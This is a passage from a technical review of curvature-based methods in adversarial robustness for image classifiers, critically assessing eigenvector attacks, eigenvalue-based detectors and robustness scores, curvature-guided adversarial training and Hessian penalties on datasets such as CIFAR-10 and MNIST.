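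In the same experiment, Johnson and Rim removed the part of each AutoAttack perturbation that lay along the sensitive directions, and the success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%. Removing the part in a random subspace of the same dimension reduced it only to 25.42%. A strong attack can therefore rely on directions that make weak attacks on their own. The same test would be easy to run with the eigenvectors of F on CIFAR-10, because each image has at most nine with nonzero eigenvalues.

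PGD can be a weak baseline too. Johnson and Rim ran it 20 times with 1,000 iterations each and reached a success rate of 9.79%, about a third of AutoAttack's. An eigenvector attack could beat a poorly tuned PGD attack and still be much less successful than the best available attack.

A fair comparison on CIFAR-10 would take little compute. Computing the exact top eigenvector takes ten class gradients, so the natural comparison is a ten-step PGD attack with the same l2 budget and a well-chosen step size. The test should also include a single step towards the nearest estimated decision boundary, which can use the same ten gradients as OSSA, and the combined solution, which uses both the gradient and the Hessian. AutoAttack would give a better idea of how many images any attack could fool within the budget. Double precision would rule out rounding as the cause of a difference, and adversarially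 trained networks would make the task hard enough to separate the methods.

PGD would probably outperform OSSA on ordinary networks. OSSA's advantage over one gradient step was at most 15% in perturbation length, while repeating the gradient step reduced accuracy from 38.0% to 0.2% in the test by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The result is harder to predict on adversarially trained networks. Their loss is closer to linear, so extra gradient steps add less. But the top eigenvector can be nearly parallel to the gradient, as it was in the fine-tuned network Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, and an eigenvector attack can then do little better than a gradient step.

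## Correlational measurements: does a large top eigenvalue mark a vulnerable input or model?

A spectral attack uses the direction of the top eigenvector. Several studies instead use the eigenvalue to measure how easy an image or network is to attack. Within one network, images with larger eigenvalues tend to need smaller perturbations, but the classifier's confidence could explain this just as well. Between networks, the relationship is unreliable. In one series of CIFAR-10 networks, the eigenvalue halved, yet accuracy under attack fell by more than half.

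### Eigenvalues and the smallest fooling perturbation

Zhao and colleagues computed the top eigenvalue of F for each of 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, then searched for the shortest perturbation that fooled the network. Its length fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the eigenvalue. They show this in a scatter plot, without a correlation coefficient, and conclude that the eigenvalue reflects how vulnerable the network is around an image.

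Confidence alone can produce the same straight line. Take a classifier with two classes, and let w be the difference between the logit gradients and m the difference between the logits. If the network is linear over the whole step, the distance to the decision boundary is m/‖w‖. The top eigenvalue λ₁ is p₁p₂‖w‖², and for a confident prediction p₁p₂ is close to exp(−m). Taking logarithms gives

distance ≈ (2 log ‖w‖ − log λ₁) / ‖w‖

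If ‖w‖ is the same for every image, this is a downward-sloping line in log λ₁. The table uses ‖w‖ = 4.

| Probability of the predicted class | Top eigenvalue | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.158 | 1.15 |
| 0.999 | 0.0160 | 1.73 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0016 | 2.30 |

Each tenfold drop in the eigenvalue adds about 0.58 to the distance. Here the eigenvalue tells an attacker nothing that the predicted probability doesn't.

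In a real network, ‖w‖ also varies between images. At a fixed confidence, a longer w raises the eigenvalue and shortens the distance, so an image can have a large eigenvalue because the network is unsure or because its logits are sensitive to the input. Comparing images with equal confidence would separate these two causes, but Zhao and colleagues report neither the confidence nor the gradient lengths of their 800 images.

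The scatter plot is also not evidence that the eigenvector is a better direction than the gradient, because the correlation appears even with two classes, where the two directions are the same.

### Detecting attacked inputs

If attacks move images to places where the top eigenvalue is large, a defender could use the eigenvalues to detect attacked images. On the MNIST test set, Zhao and colleagues found that images perturbed by a gradient step mostly had larger top eigenvalues than clean images, with some overlap. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the 20 largest eigenvalues for each image to distinguish attacked images from clean images and images with random noise.

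The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector ranks a random attacked image above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 50%. The baseline combines two older signals: how close the image's features are to those of the training data, and how much the network's predictions vary when dropout stays on.

| Attack | MNIST, eigenvalues | MNIST, baseline | CIFAR-10, eigenvalues | CIFAR-10, baseline |
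|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 96.11% | 82.43% | 80.18% | 76.40% |
| Gradient step towards a chosen class | 98.47% | 95.78% | 93.68% | 94.45% |
| Optimisation-based attack | 95.67% | 95.35% | 99.45% | 93.77% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 99.10% | 98.81% | 99.43% | 98.90% |
| OSSA | 93.13% | 85.97% | 98.01% | 93.54% |

The eigenvalues did better in nine of the ten comparisons. But both datasets have ten classes, so F has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, and at least 11 of the 20 inputs to the random forest should have been exactly zero. Any nonzero values there came from rounding error or from the duplicate eigenvalues that Lanczos iteration can produce.

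Confidence could explain these scores too. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary leaves two classes with nearly equal probabilities, and the eigenvalue is then close to its peak. An attack that goes further can end in a confident wrong prediction with a small eigenvalue, but a random forest can learn to flag unusually small values as well as large ones. Zhao and colleagues did not include the obvious control, a detector given only the ten class probabilities sorted by size, so their results don't show what the eigenvalues add beyond confidence.

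They also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on others, with AUCs on MNIST between 89% and 99%. The detector trained on OSSA did worst. They suggest that OSSA's perturbations lie in fewer directions, which gives the detector less varied training examples. That might explain poor results on other attacks, but this detector also scored only 89.67% on OSSA itself, where the one trained on gradient steps towards a chosen class scored 98.57%.

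An attacker who knows about the detector may be able to evade it easily. In the two-class linear model, swapping the two probabilities leaves p₁p₂, and therefore the top eigenvalue, unchanged. An attack can do this by moving the image as far past the decision boundary as it started in front of it, which takes a perturbation twice the minimum length. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers evaded other detectors by changing the attack's objective, but they don't test such an attack on their own detector.

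### Networks trained with different batch sizes

Yao and colleagues trained the same small CIFAR-10 network with eight batch sizes and measured the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian for each image. The figures below are for test images, and the attack is a single sign step with l-infinity size 0.02.

| Batch size | Clean accuracy | Top eigenvalue | Gradient norm | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
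| 16 | 77.68% | 200.7 | 20.41 | 30.38% |
| 32 | 76.77% | 234.5 | 23.55 | 31.23% |
| 64 | 77.32% | 195.0 | 21.47 | 32.59% |
| 128 | 78.84% | 128.1 | 13.98 | 25.20% |
| 256 | 78.54% | 132.4 | 14.08 | 19.99% |
| 512 | 79.25% | 100.0 | 10.42 | 12.94% |
| 1,024 | 78.50% | 146.9 | 13.33 | 8.40% |
| 2,048 | 77.31% | 240.2 | 18.08 | 3.77% |

Across the eight networks, the top eigenvalue has almost no rank correlation with accuracy under attack (0.10). The network with batch size 512 has the smallest eigenvalue but is the third least robust. From batch size 16 to 512, the eigenvalue and the gradient norm both halve, while accuracy under attack drops from 30.38% to 12.94%.

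A second CIFAR-10 architecture clearly showed the opposite of the expected relationship. As the batch size rose from 256 to 2,048, the eigenvalue fell from 704 to 260 and accuracy under attack fell from 38% to 16%. On MNIST, the result depends on which images are used. For training images, the eigenvalue rose from 0.07 to 0.36 as accuracy under a sign step of 0.2 fell from 53% to 19%, as expected. For test images, accuracy fell by as much, but the eigenvalue stayed between 0.39 and 0.52 and was lowest for the least robust network.

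Yao and colleagues conclude that neither the input eigenvalue nor the gradient norm correlates with accuracy under attack. They suggest that large batches may produce less stable decision boundaries, which a small perturbation can cross even where the loss is fairly flat.

The attack is weak, although using ten steps made no observed difference in this experiment. How the eigenvalues were averaged may matter more. With batch size 16, the average eigenvalue was 200.7 on test images and 2.69 on training images, all of which the network classified correctly. Misclassified and uncertain test images probably account for much of the larger average. More than a fifth of the test images were misclassified before any attack, and their eigenvalues count towards the average even though they are not successes for the attacker. An average over only the correctly classified test images might track robustness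 better.

### The spectral norm of F as a robustness score

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless propose the average top eigenvalue of F as a score for comparing networks, where a lower value means a more robust network. They present it as a diagnostic to use alongside attacks. Their main test compares four CIFAR-10 networks, all trained on adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Network | Average top eigenvalue | Carlini-Wagner success | PGD success |
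|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

DenseNet121 is the most vulnerable network and VGG16 the least by both the score and the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the two rankings put the middle two networks in opposite order. A random ordering of four networks would match the attack's ranking at least this well one time in six. The score matches the PGD results less well, since PGD succeeds most often on the vision transformer, which has the second-best score. Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because training used a different attack. But real attackers choose their own method, so an attack absent from training is arguably the better test.

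They also average the reciprocal of the eigenvalue, and this second score gives the networks the same ranking as the Carlini-Wagner attack. However, a few images that a network classifies very confidently can determine this average. For the same architectures without adversarial training, the second score ranked VGG16 last, although PGD succeeded on only 77% of images against VGG16 and on at least 99% against each of the others.

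The attack figures are uncertain. Each network's two success rates are exact fractions of fewer than 100 images (17 and 66 out of 74 for the ResNet), which suggests a sample of about 100. Another table, based on 500 images, lists what appears to be the same ResNet with a Carlini-Wagner success rate of 29.60% instead of 22.97%. The Carlini-Wagner attack also has no fixed perturbation budget. It searches for a small perturbation that works, and here it had only 20 steps, so a low success rate may partly mean that the search stopped too early.

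The rankings break down further across datasets. These figures are all for a ResNet18.

| Dataset | Average top eigenvalue | Carlini-Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5.95 | 37.08% | 98.88% |
| ImageNet | 1.11 | 95.24% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 29.60% | 86.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 62.07% | 94.83% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.51 | 38.64% | 88.64% |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

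MNIST is at the bottom of every column, but the order of the other five datasets by eigenvalue is almost unrelated to their order by Carlini-Wagner success (rank correlation −0.10). Zhang and colleagues write that the metrics agree on the X-rays and CIFAR-100. The PGD results agree with their score there, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds far more often on CIFAR-100, even though CIFAR-100 has the better score.

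The top eigenvalue may be an unreliable sign of vulnerability partly because it depends on the scale of the logits. Rescaling them, as in the three-class example, changes the eigenvalue without moving any decision boundary. In the two-class network with ‖w‖ = 4, doubling the logits lowers the eigenvalue from 0.158 to 0.0065 for an image with a confidence of 0.99, but raises it from 3.8 to 13.6 for an image with a confidence of 0.6. The less certain image still has the larger eigenvalue, so the ranking within the network does not change. But the network's average can rise or fall, depending on how many of its predictions are confident. Zhang and colleagues describe the weighting by confidence as an advantage of their score over simpler gradient measures, but it also makes the score sensitive to the scale of the logits, which has no effect on robustness.

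Their simpler measure, based on the length of the logit gradients, ranked the four CIFAR-10 networks in the same order as the average eigenvalue did. In these tests, the eigenvalue took more computation without improving the ranking.

### Networks along a path

The strongest evidence that a large top eigenvalue marks vulnerability comes from Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one that introduced OSSA, in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*. They connected pairs of trained networks by a curve through weight space and trained the curve so that every network on it had a low loss on clean images. They picked nine evenly spaced networks on each curve, attacked them with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, and computed the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian by power iteration.

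The clean loss was similar all along each curve, but the loss under attack peaked in the middle, most clearly when at least one end was an adversarially trained network. The eigenvalue rose and fell with the loss under attack. Zhao, Chen and colleagues report a high correlation between the two for all three kinds of pair on CIFAR-10 (two ordinary networks, two adversarially trained ones, and one of each) and for the two kinds they tested on CIFAR-100.

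This design controls for more than the others do, because the architecture and dataset are fixed and the steady clean loss limits how much average confidence can vary. But nine neighbouring points on a smooth curve are far from independent, and any two quantities that both peak in the middle will correlate strongly. The gradient norm may well peak there too, in which case it would predict the loss under attack equally well.

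The eigenvalue also tracked the loss under attack better than it tracked the error rate. Zhao, Chen and colleagues note that it did not necessarily correlate well with the share of adversarial examples the network misclassified, which is what matters to an attacker who wants to change the prediction.

Their proof that the loss under attack should follow the eigenvalue has a gap. It assumes that the clean loss is constant along the path, then differentiates this equality with respect to the input to show that the gradient norm is constant too. This step is valid only if the equality holds for every input near the image. But then all the networks on the path would also have the same loss on the perturbed image, and there would be no hump. If the equality holds only at the image itself, the gradients can differ along the path, and those differences could account for the hump.

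The proof also requires the gradient to be nearly parallel to the top eigenvector. The paper cites measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for this, but in those measurements the two were close to parallel only after adversarial fine-tuning. So the argument is more plausible for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

### Backdoors that work before the spectrum changes

A backdoor is a different kind of vulnerability. Granziol planted small patterns in falsely labelled training images, which taught the network to assign the false label to any image with the pattern. Granziol then varied the share of poisoned training images and measured how much the top eigenvector of the input Hessian, estimated by Lanczos iteration, overlapped with the pattern. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the backdoor became effective at shares too low to produce a noticeable overlap. At high shares,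 the overlap could collapse again while the backdoor still worked.

Granziol explains the delay with kernel regression, a simpler method that stands in for a very wide network. It predicts from an image's similarity to the training examples. If the poisoned examples shift the prediction for an image with the pattern by Δf, they add curvature of

(r²/ℓ⁴) (Δf)²

where r is the distance from that image to the poisoned examples and ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. With ℓ = 1 and Δf = 1, the added curvature is 1 when r is 1 but only 0.01 when r is 0.1. A poison can therefore have its full effect on the prediction and add almost no curvature, provided that the network treats the new image as a near copy of the poisoned ones. For a linear kernel the factor in front of (Δf)² doesn't vanish in this way, so the theory predicts no such delay.

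A defender can't conclude from an unremarkable spectrum that a network has no backdoor. The input Hessian describes the loss only for small changes to an image, but a backdoor pattern can change a few pixels by a large amount.

### Missing controls

A better test would check whether the top eigenvalue of F helps predict the size of the smallest fooling perturbation after accounting for confidence and the estimated distance to the nearest decision boundary. This would need little new computation, because the K class gradients that give the exact eigenvalue also give the distance estimate, which does not change when the logits are rescaled. None of these studies makes this comparison.

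Comparisons between networks also need a common logit scale. A researcher could divide each network's logits by a constant chosen to give all the networks the same average confidence, then average the eigenvalues over only the correctly classified images. Four networks are too few for a useful ranking, but the RobustBench leaderboard has many more with published AutoAttack results. Zhang and colleagues say that testing hundreds of large models would take too much computation, but they plan to test the top ones.

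Even with all these controls, a strong correlation would link vulnerability only to the size of the curvature, not to its direction. It could help a defender find fragile images without labels, or help an attacker choose which images to try first. Only an attack experiment can show whether the top eigenvector is the best direction in which to perturb them.

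## Training experiments that use leading curvature directions

Wei and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on examples perturbed by a single step along the top eigenvector of F. Their ResNet-50 reached 72.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, ten points more than a network trained on PGD examples. But a multi-step gradient method in the same paper came within about 1.5 points of that, so the eigenvector probably explains only a small part of the gain. Other groups have trained on inverse-Hessian perturbations or added a curvature penalty to the loss. These methods can also raise robust accuracy, although in one direct comparison a penalty on first derivatives worked better than one on the Hessian.

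### What training can show about a direction

Adversarial training trains a network to keep the loss low on the worst perturbed image within the budget. Each update first searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. By Danskin's theorem, the weight update can treat the perturbation as fixed if the search has found the worst one. If the search finds a poor direction, training lowers the loss on a weaker perturbation and the network stays vulnerable to stronger ones.

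If the top eigenvector is a good substitute for the worst direction, a network trained on perturbations along it should resist attacks not used in training. This test is indirect, because training with a rough approximation of the worst direction can also work well. Virtual adversarial training, for example, gets good results from one step of power iteration. Robust accuracy also depends on the rest of the training recipe, so a fair comparison has to change only the direction.

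### Structured Confidence Perturbation

Wei and colleagues call their method Structured Confidence Perturbation (SCP). For each training image, it computes the top eigenvector u of F, the direction that OSSA also uses, and adds (8/255) sign(u) to the image. Each update then averages the loss over the original and perturbed images.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-50. AutoAttack had an l2 budget of 0.5, while the ten-step Carlini-Wagner attack had no fixed budget. TRADES adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the outputs for the clean and perturbed images. PIFGSM is an iterated gradient attack that spreads its changes over patches of the image. SPP, the paper's other new method, takes several gradient steps on the sum of the cross-entropy loss and the KL divergence.

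| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct predictions changed by AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.38% | 48.30% | 62.49% | 17.10% |
| TRADES | 80.20% | 50.09% | 64.69% | 19.34% |
| PIFGSM | 80.40% | 52.74% | 67.79% | 15.68% |
| SPP | 83.12% | 61.10% | 70.99% | 14.59% |
| SCP | 83.24% | 59.02% | 72.50% | 12.90% |

SCP also had the highest AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Its lead was smaller in a separate comparison with recent methods on CIFAR-10, where the best of those methods reached 68.89% and SCP reached 70.47% on ResNet-18.

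About two thirds of SCP's ten-point lead over PGD training comes from its higher clean accuracy. If the PGD-trained ResNet-50 had SCP's clean accuracy and still lost 17.10% of its correct predictions to AutoAttack, its robust accuracy would be 69.0%. The PGD baseline may also be poorly tuned, since its clean accuracy falls from 78.87% on ResNet-18 to 75.38% on the deeper ResNet-50, while SCP's rises slightly. The paper lists the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but not the number of PGD steps or the step size.

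### How much the eigenvector contributes

SPP is the closest to a control, because it uses the same mix of clean and perturbed images as SCP but relies only on gradients. SCP beat SPP under AutoAttack by 0.3 points on ResNet-18, 0.8 on ResNet-34 and 1.5 on ResNet-50, but trailed it under the Carlini-Wagner attack by 5.1, 5.3 and 2.1 points. Wei and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

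SPP's own lead over PGD training is hard to explain by its attack. On ResNet-18, SPP reached 70.15% under AutoAttack and PGD training 62.37%, which the paper attributes to the added KL term. But the gradients of the two terms at a perturbed image with probabilities p′ and logit Jacobian J′ are

- cross-entropy: J′ᵀ(p′ − y)
- KL divergence: J′ᵀ(p′ − p)

When the network is confident and correct on the clean image, p is close to y, so the two gradients are nearly the same and adding them hardly changes the sign step. Wei and colleagues also varied the weight on the KL term from 0.1 to 2 and found only mild changes in accuracy. If the KL term caused most of the eight-point gain, reducing its weight to 0.1 should have removed much of it. Some other difference in training seems more likely to explain it, and SCP may benefit from that difference too. It could be the clean half of each batch, if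 the PGD baseline trained only on perturbed images.

Wei and colleagues did not train a network on one sign step along the gradient, with the same budget and share of clean images as SCP. This would be the most informative baseline because only the direction would differ. All the older attacks they used for training take several gradient steps. The comparison should also include a version of SCP that chooses the sign of u to raise the loss.

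### Budgets and overfitting to one step

SCP trains with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, but the AutoAttack test uses an l2 budget of 0.5. An l2 attack can concentrate its changes on a few pixels and exceed 8/255 there. If it spreads them evenly over a CIFAR image, each value changes by only about 2.3/255. The 72.50% therefore can't be compared with the 75.28% at the top of the l-infinity leaderboard, and it doesn't measure how well SCP resists attacks at its training budget.

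One-step training also risks catastrophic overfitting to the training step. The l2 algorithm of Teymourian and colleagues starts from a random point at the edge of the budget and draws a random step length for each pixel value, so the network trains on more varied perturbations. SCP always takes a full-length step from the original image. Its arbitrary choice of sign adds some variety but allows only two perturbations for a given eigenvector.

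The results suggest that SCP avoided a severe collapse. The overfitted network described earlier failed at steps of only 2/255, so AutoAttack at an l2 budget of 0.5 should have exposed a similar failure. Wei and colleagues also made adversarial examples on three ResNet-18 networks and tested them on other architectures. An SCP-trained DenseNet-121 kept between 94.2% and 94.7% of its correct predictions on these examples, compared with 84.6% when AutoAttack targeted it directly. If the network had only made its gradients uninformative (gradient masking), transferred examples would often work better than direct attacks. AutoAttack at 8/255 in l-infinity would be a stricter test of overfitting.

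### Eigenvalues after training

SCP greatly reduced the top eigenvalue of F. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MIFGSM is an iterated gradient attack with momentum.

| Training method | Median top eigenvalue | Images with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1438 | 33.96% | 62.37% |
| TRADES | 0.3011 | 24.36% | 64.93% |
| PIFGSM | 0.1332 | 33.10% | 64.22% |
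| MIFGSM | 0.2257 | 26.83% | 64.11% |
| SPP | 0.1131 | 32.61% | 70.15% |
| SCP | 0.0287 | 45.03% | 70.47% |

SCP's median eigenvalue is a fifth of the PGD-trained network's and a quarter of SPP's, yet SCP and SPP have almost the same robust accuracy. Among the four older methods, TRADES has both the largest median eigenvalue and the highest accuracy under AutoAttack. The eigenvalue therefore doesn't track robustness well here either.

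Wei and colleagues interpret the smaller eigenvalues as a sign that the loss has flattened along its most sensitive direction. This is plausible because SCP trains on that direction. But higher confidence would also shrink the eigenvalues, so a fair comparison needs a common logit scale.

### Weaker results on Tiny-ImageNet and vision transformers

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SPP beat SCP under AutoAttack on all three networks, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. SCP's accuracy was between 23.2% and 24.3%. Wei and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, the greater stability of SPP's repeated steps, and a noisier estimate of F when there are many classes.

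The first reason is weak because F has no sampling noise in SCP. Underfitting is a more convincing reason. The SCP-trained networks classified only about a third of clean images correctly, so many predictions were probably uncertain, which can make the top eigenvector unstable. Perturbing an image along this eigenvector may also move probability between two wrong classes, in which case the network learns little about the true class from the perturbed image.

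On CIFAR-10, every method Wei and colleagues tested did worse on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 than on convolutional networks. For two of the older methods, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.39% and 48.53% on the transformer, compared with 61.03% and 62.68% on DenseNet-121. They explain that transformers trained from scratch need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, and that attention makes the gradients noisier.

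To support the second explanation, they measured how much the average gradient length varied between batches. The standard deviation divided by the mean was 0.345 for the transformer, 0.268 for DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for ResNet-18. This is weak evidence of the eigenvector's accuracy, because gradients can vary in length between batches even when each image's eigenvector is exact. Their finding that the direction derived from F was less stable on the transformer is more relevant, because a direction that changes quickly around an image may no longer be useful after a step of 8/255.

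### Training on Krylov-subspace examples

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, also train on second-order perturbations, but they don't use the top eigenvector. They use the inverse-Hessian direction H⁻¹g, which gives the top eigenvector less weight than the gradient does. They approximate it by a combination of vectors from a Krylov subspace:

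δ ≈ β₀g + β₁Hg + … + β_{m−1}H^{m−1}g

The GMRES (generalised minimum residual) solver finds the combination that makes Hδ as close as possible to g. The algorithm then takes a small step, recomputes the direction at the new point and repeats. The journal version, *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has the same derivation and main results.

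They choose GMRES because they take the Hessian to be nonsymmetric. But the Hessian is symmetric wherever the second derivatives are continuous, so a Lanczos-based solver could replace GMRES and use less storage.

The sizes of Qian and colleagues' Krylov subspaces also suggest that the Hessian-vector products were inaccurate. Their runs start in the span of the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, so for a ReLU network they should end within 9 products on CIFAR-10 and 99 on their 100-class version of ImageNet. At a tolerance of 0.001, they list subspace sizes of 65 and 746. They estimate each product from two gradients and recommend a step of at most 0.00001, which is small enough for rounding errors to matter.

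The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. SOAR, an earlier method, penalises a second-order approximation of the worst-case loss.

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Krylov attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 80.64% | 42.86% | 40.59% | 38.19% |
| TRADES | 85.61% | 45.38% | 41.34% | 40.26% |
| SOAR | 87.95% | 56.06% | 19.66% | 35.45% |
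| Krylov examples | 85.47% | 54.72% | 45.98% | 49.27% |

Training on Krylov examples gave the best accuracy under AutoAttack, 5.4 points above PGD training. On the ImageNet subset, it reached 52.99%, versus 48.66% for PGD training. But the network seems to have partly adapted to the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 3.3 points higher under the Krylov attack than under AutoAttack, while the networks trained with PGD and TRADES were less accurate under the Krylov attack.

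The MNIST results are less favourable and harder to believe. ResNet-18 had 39.10% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on Krylov examples, compared with 49.10% after PGD training. An ordinary ResNet-18 had 0.07% accuracy after one sign step of 8/255, while the small MNIST network of Yao and colleagues still had 60.37% after a sign step more than three times as large. The tables also list the same clean and PGD accuracy for SOAR on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, which looks like a copying error.

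The method is slow. On an RTX 3090, generating Krylov examples for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images took an hour longer than running AutoAttack. At the same settings, generating them for the 50,000 training images in each of 300 epochs would take more than 250 hours. The Hessian-vector products were also inaccurate, so it is hard to say which direction the networks trained on.

### A Fisher penalty that mostly limits confidence

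A defender can also add a curvature penalty to the training loss. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, set out to penalise the top eigenvalue of F. They write F as PᵀGP, where P is the Jacobian of the class probabilities with respect to the input and G is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/p_k. They then drop P and replace the top eigenvalue of G with its trace, which gives the penalty

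μ Σ_k 1/p_k

This takes almost no extra computation, but it isn't the trace of F. It contains no derivatives with respect to the input, so it acts on the network's confidence and only indirectly on its sensitivity to the input. The second substitution was also unnecessary, because the top eigenvalue of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry.

With ten classes and μ = 0.02, one of the settings Shen and colleagues tested, the combined loss for one image is smallest when the true class has a probability of about 0.31 and each other class about 0.077. If the logit gradients are orthonormal and stay fixed, lowering the confidence from 0.99 to 0.31 raises the top eigenvalue of F from 0.011 to 0.24. If the network instead lowers its confidence by shrinking all its logits, the eigenvalue barely changes, ending at about 0.010. The penalty therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the top eigenvalue, the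 quantity in the paper's title, and Shen and colleagues don't report its value after training.

On MNIST, the penalty largely removed the network's weakness to OSSA but not its weakness to gradient-based attacks. With μ = 0.022, OSSA perturbations of length 6 fooled the network less than 10% of the time, and clean accuracy was 98.8%. With μ = 0.02, however, three other one-step attacks fooled it more than 60% of the time at the same length. The average distance that DeepFool needed to fool the network rose by only 24%.

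A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* (2024), also uses a penalty based on the network's geometry. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that included AutoAttack, this penalty improved robustness more than a Jacobian or Fisher penalty did.

### Penalising the Hessian

*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* penalises the curvature of the margins between classes, not the curvature of the loss. For predicted class t and rival class k, the margin is f = z_t − z_k. Any perturbation that makes the rival win must satisfy, for every R > 0,

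‖δ‖ ≥ min{R, f / (‖∇f‖ + ½Rκ)}

where κ is the largest operator norm of the margin's Hessian within distance R of the image. In the l2 case, the operator norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue. A small gradient and low curvature therefore guarantee a minimum distance to the decision boundary. The penalty measures curvature only at the image itself, however, so training doesn't establish the guarantee.

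In a ReLU network, the margins have zero second derivatives at almost every input, so this penalty would have no effect. The experiments therefore use Swish, a smooth activation. For each rival class, the algorithm runs ten steps of gradient ascent to find the vector v that maximizes ‖Hv‖, where H here is the Hessian of the margin. With ten classes, each weight update takes 90 of these steps per image.

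Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a penalty that takes less compute, with the gradient direction in place of v. On an undefended MNIST network, this penalty often gave a much smaller value than the ascent did, as expected if the gradient and the top eigenvector are not parallel.

On MNIST, the Hessian penalty did about as well as adversarial training and a gradient-only penalty for budgets up to 4, and better than both at larger budgets. On Fashion-MNIST, it beat the gradient-only penalty but trailed adversarial training up to a budget of 4. The attacks were fairly strong, with 50 PGD steps, ten random starts and two loss functions. But the datasets were small, and nobody appears to have tested this penalty under AutoAttack.

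### Using Lanczos iteration to compute the penalty

In *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022) use Lanczos iteration to find v, then hold v fixed while changing the weights to reduce ‖Hv‖. They show that the gradient ascent in the earlier method is closely related to power iteration and should usually converge more slowly than Lanczos. Their implementation processes a batch of images together.

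The experiments involved training a ResNet-18 with a smooth softplus activation and comparing Lanczos with power iteration at equal numbers of iterations. Both methods were also applied to the Jacobian, which contains only first derivatives. The table reports robust accuracy under 20-step l-infinity PGD, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
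|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 0.0% | 73.7% | 0.0% |
| Hessian, power iteration | 70.2% | 34.8% | 43.1% | 17.3% |
| Hessian, Lanczos | 73.4% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 19.6% |
| Jacobian, power iteration | 75.9% | 45.6% | 37.4% | 20.2% |
| Jacobian, Lanczos | 75.6% | 45.7% | 38.2% | 21.1% |

For the Hessian, Lanczos improved both clean and robust accuracy, probably because it found a better direction in the same number of iterations. For the Jacobian, the two solvers performed almost equally on CIFAR-10, where, as Cui and colleagues point out, the matrix is only 10 by 10.

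The Jacobian penalty gave higher robust accuracy than the Hessian penalty on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it also gave higher clean accuracy, so the difference there is not just a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. These experiments support using Lanczos to compute a curvature penalty, but they don't suggest that curvature is the best thing to penalise.

The number of Lanczos iterations rose from 2 to 16 during training. Over the whole run, Lanczos took 120% longer than a penalty that uses a single random vector. That penalty also needs a Hessian-vector product, so the overhead compared with ordinary training would be larger. Some of this overhead may be avoidable, because the algorithm applies Lanczos to H², which takes two Hessian-vector products per iteration. Applying Lanczos to H and taking the eigenvalue of largest magnitude would search a larger Krylov subspace with the same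 number of products.

The lack of an AutoAttack test is a more serious problem. SOAR, another second-order penalty, did far worse under AutoAttack than under PGD in Qian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. A Hessian penalty could fail in the same way.

Johnson and Rim used AutoAttack to test a penalty on their sensitive directions, which they calculate without input gradients. On MNIST, training with the penalty took about as long as adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. The network was as robust as one trained with 40-step PGD for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's l2 norm, and matched three-step PGD training up to 2%. PGD training was better for larger perturbations.
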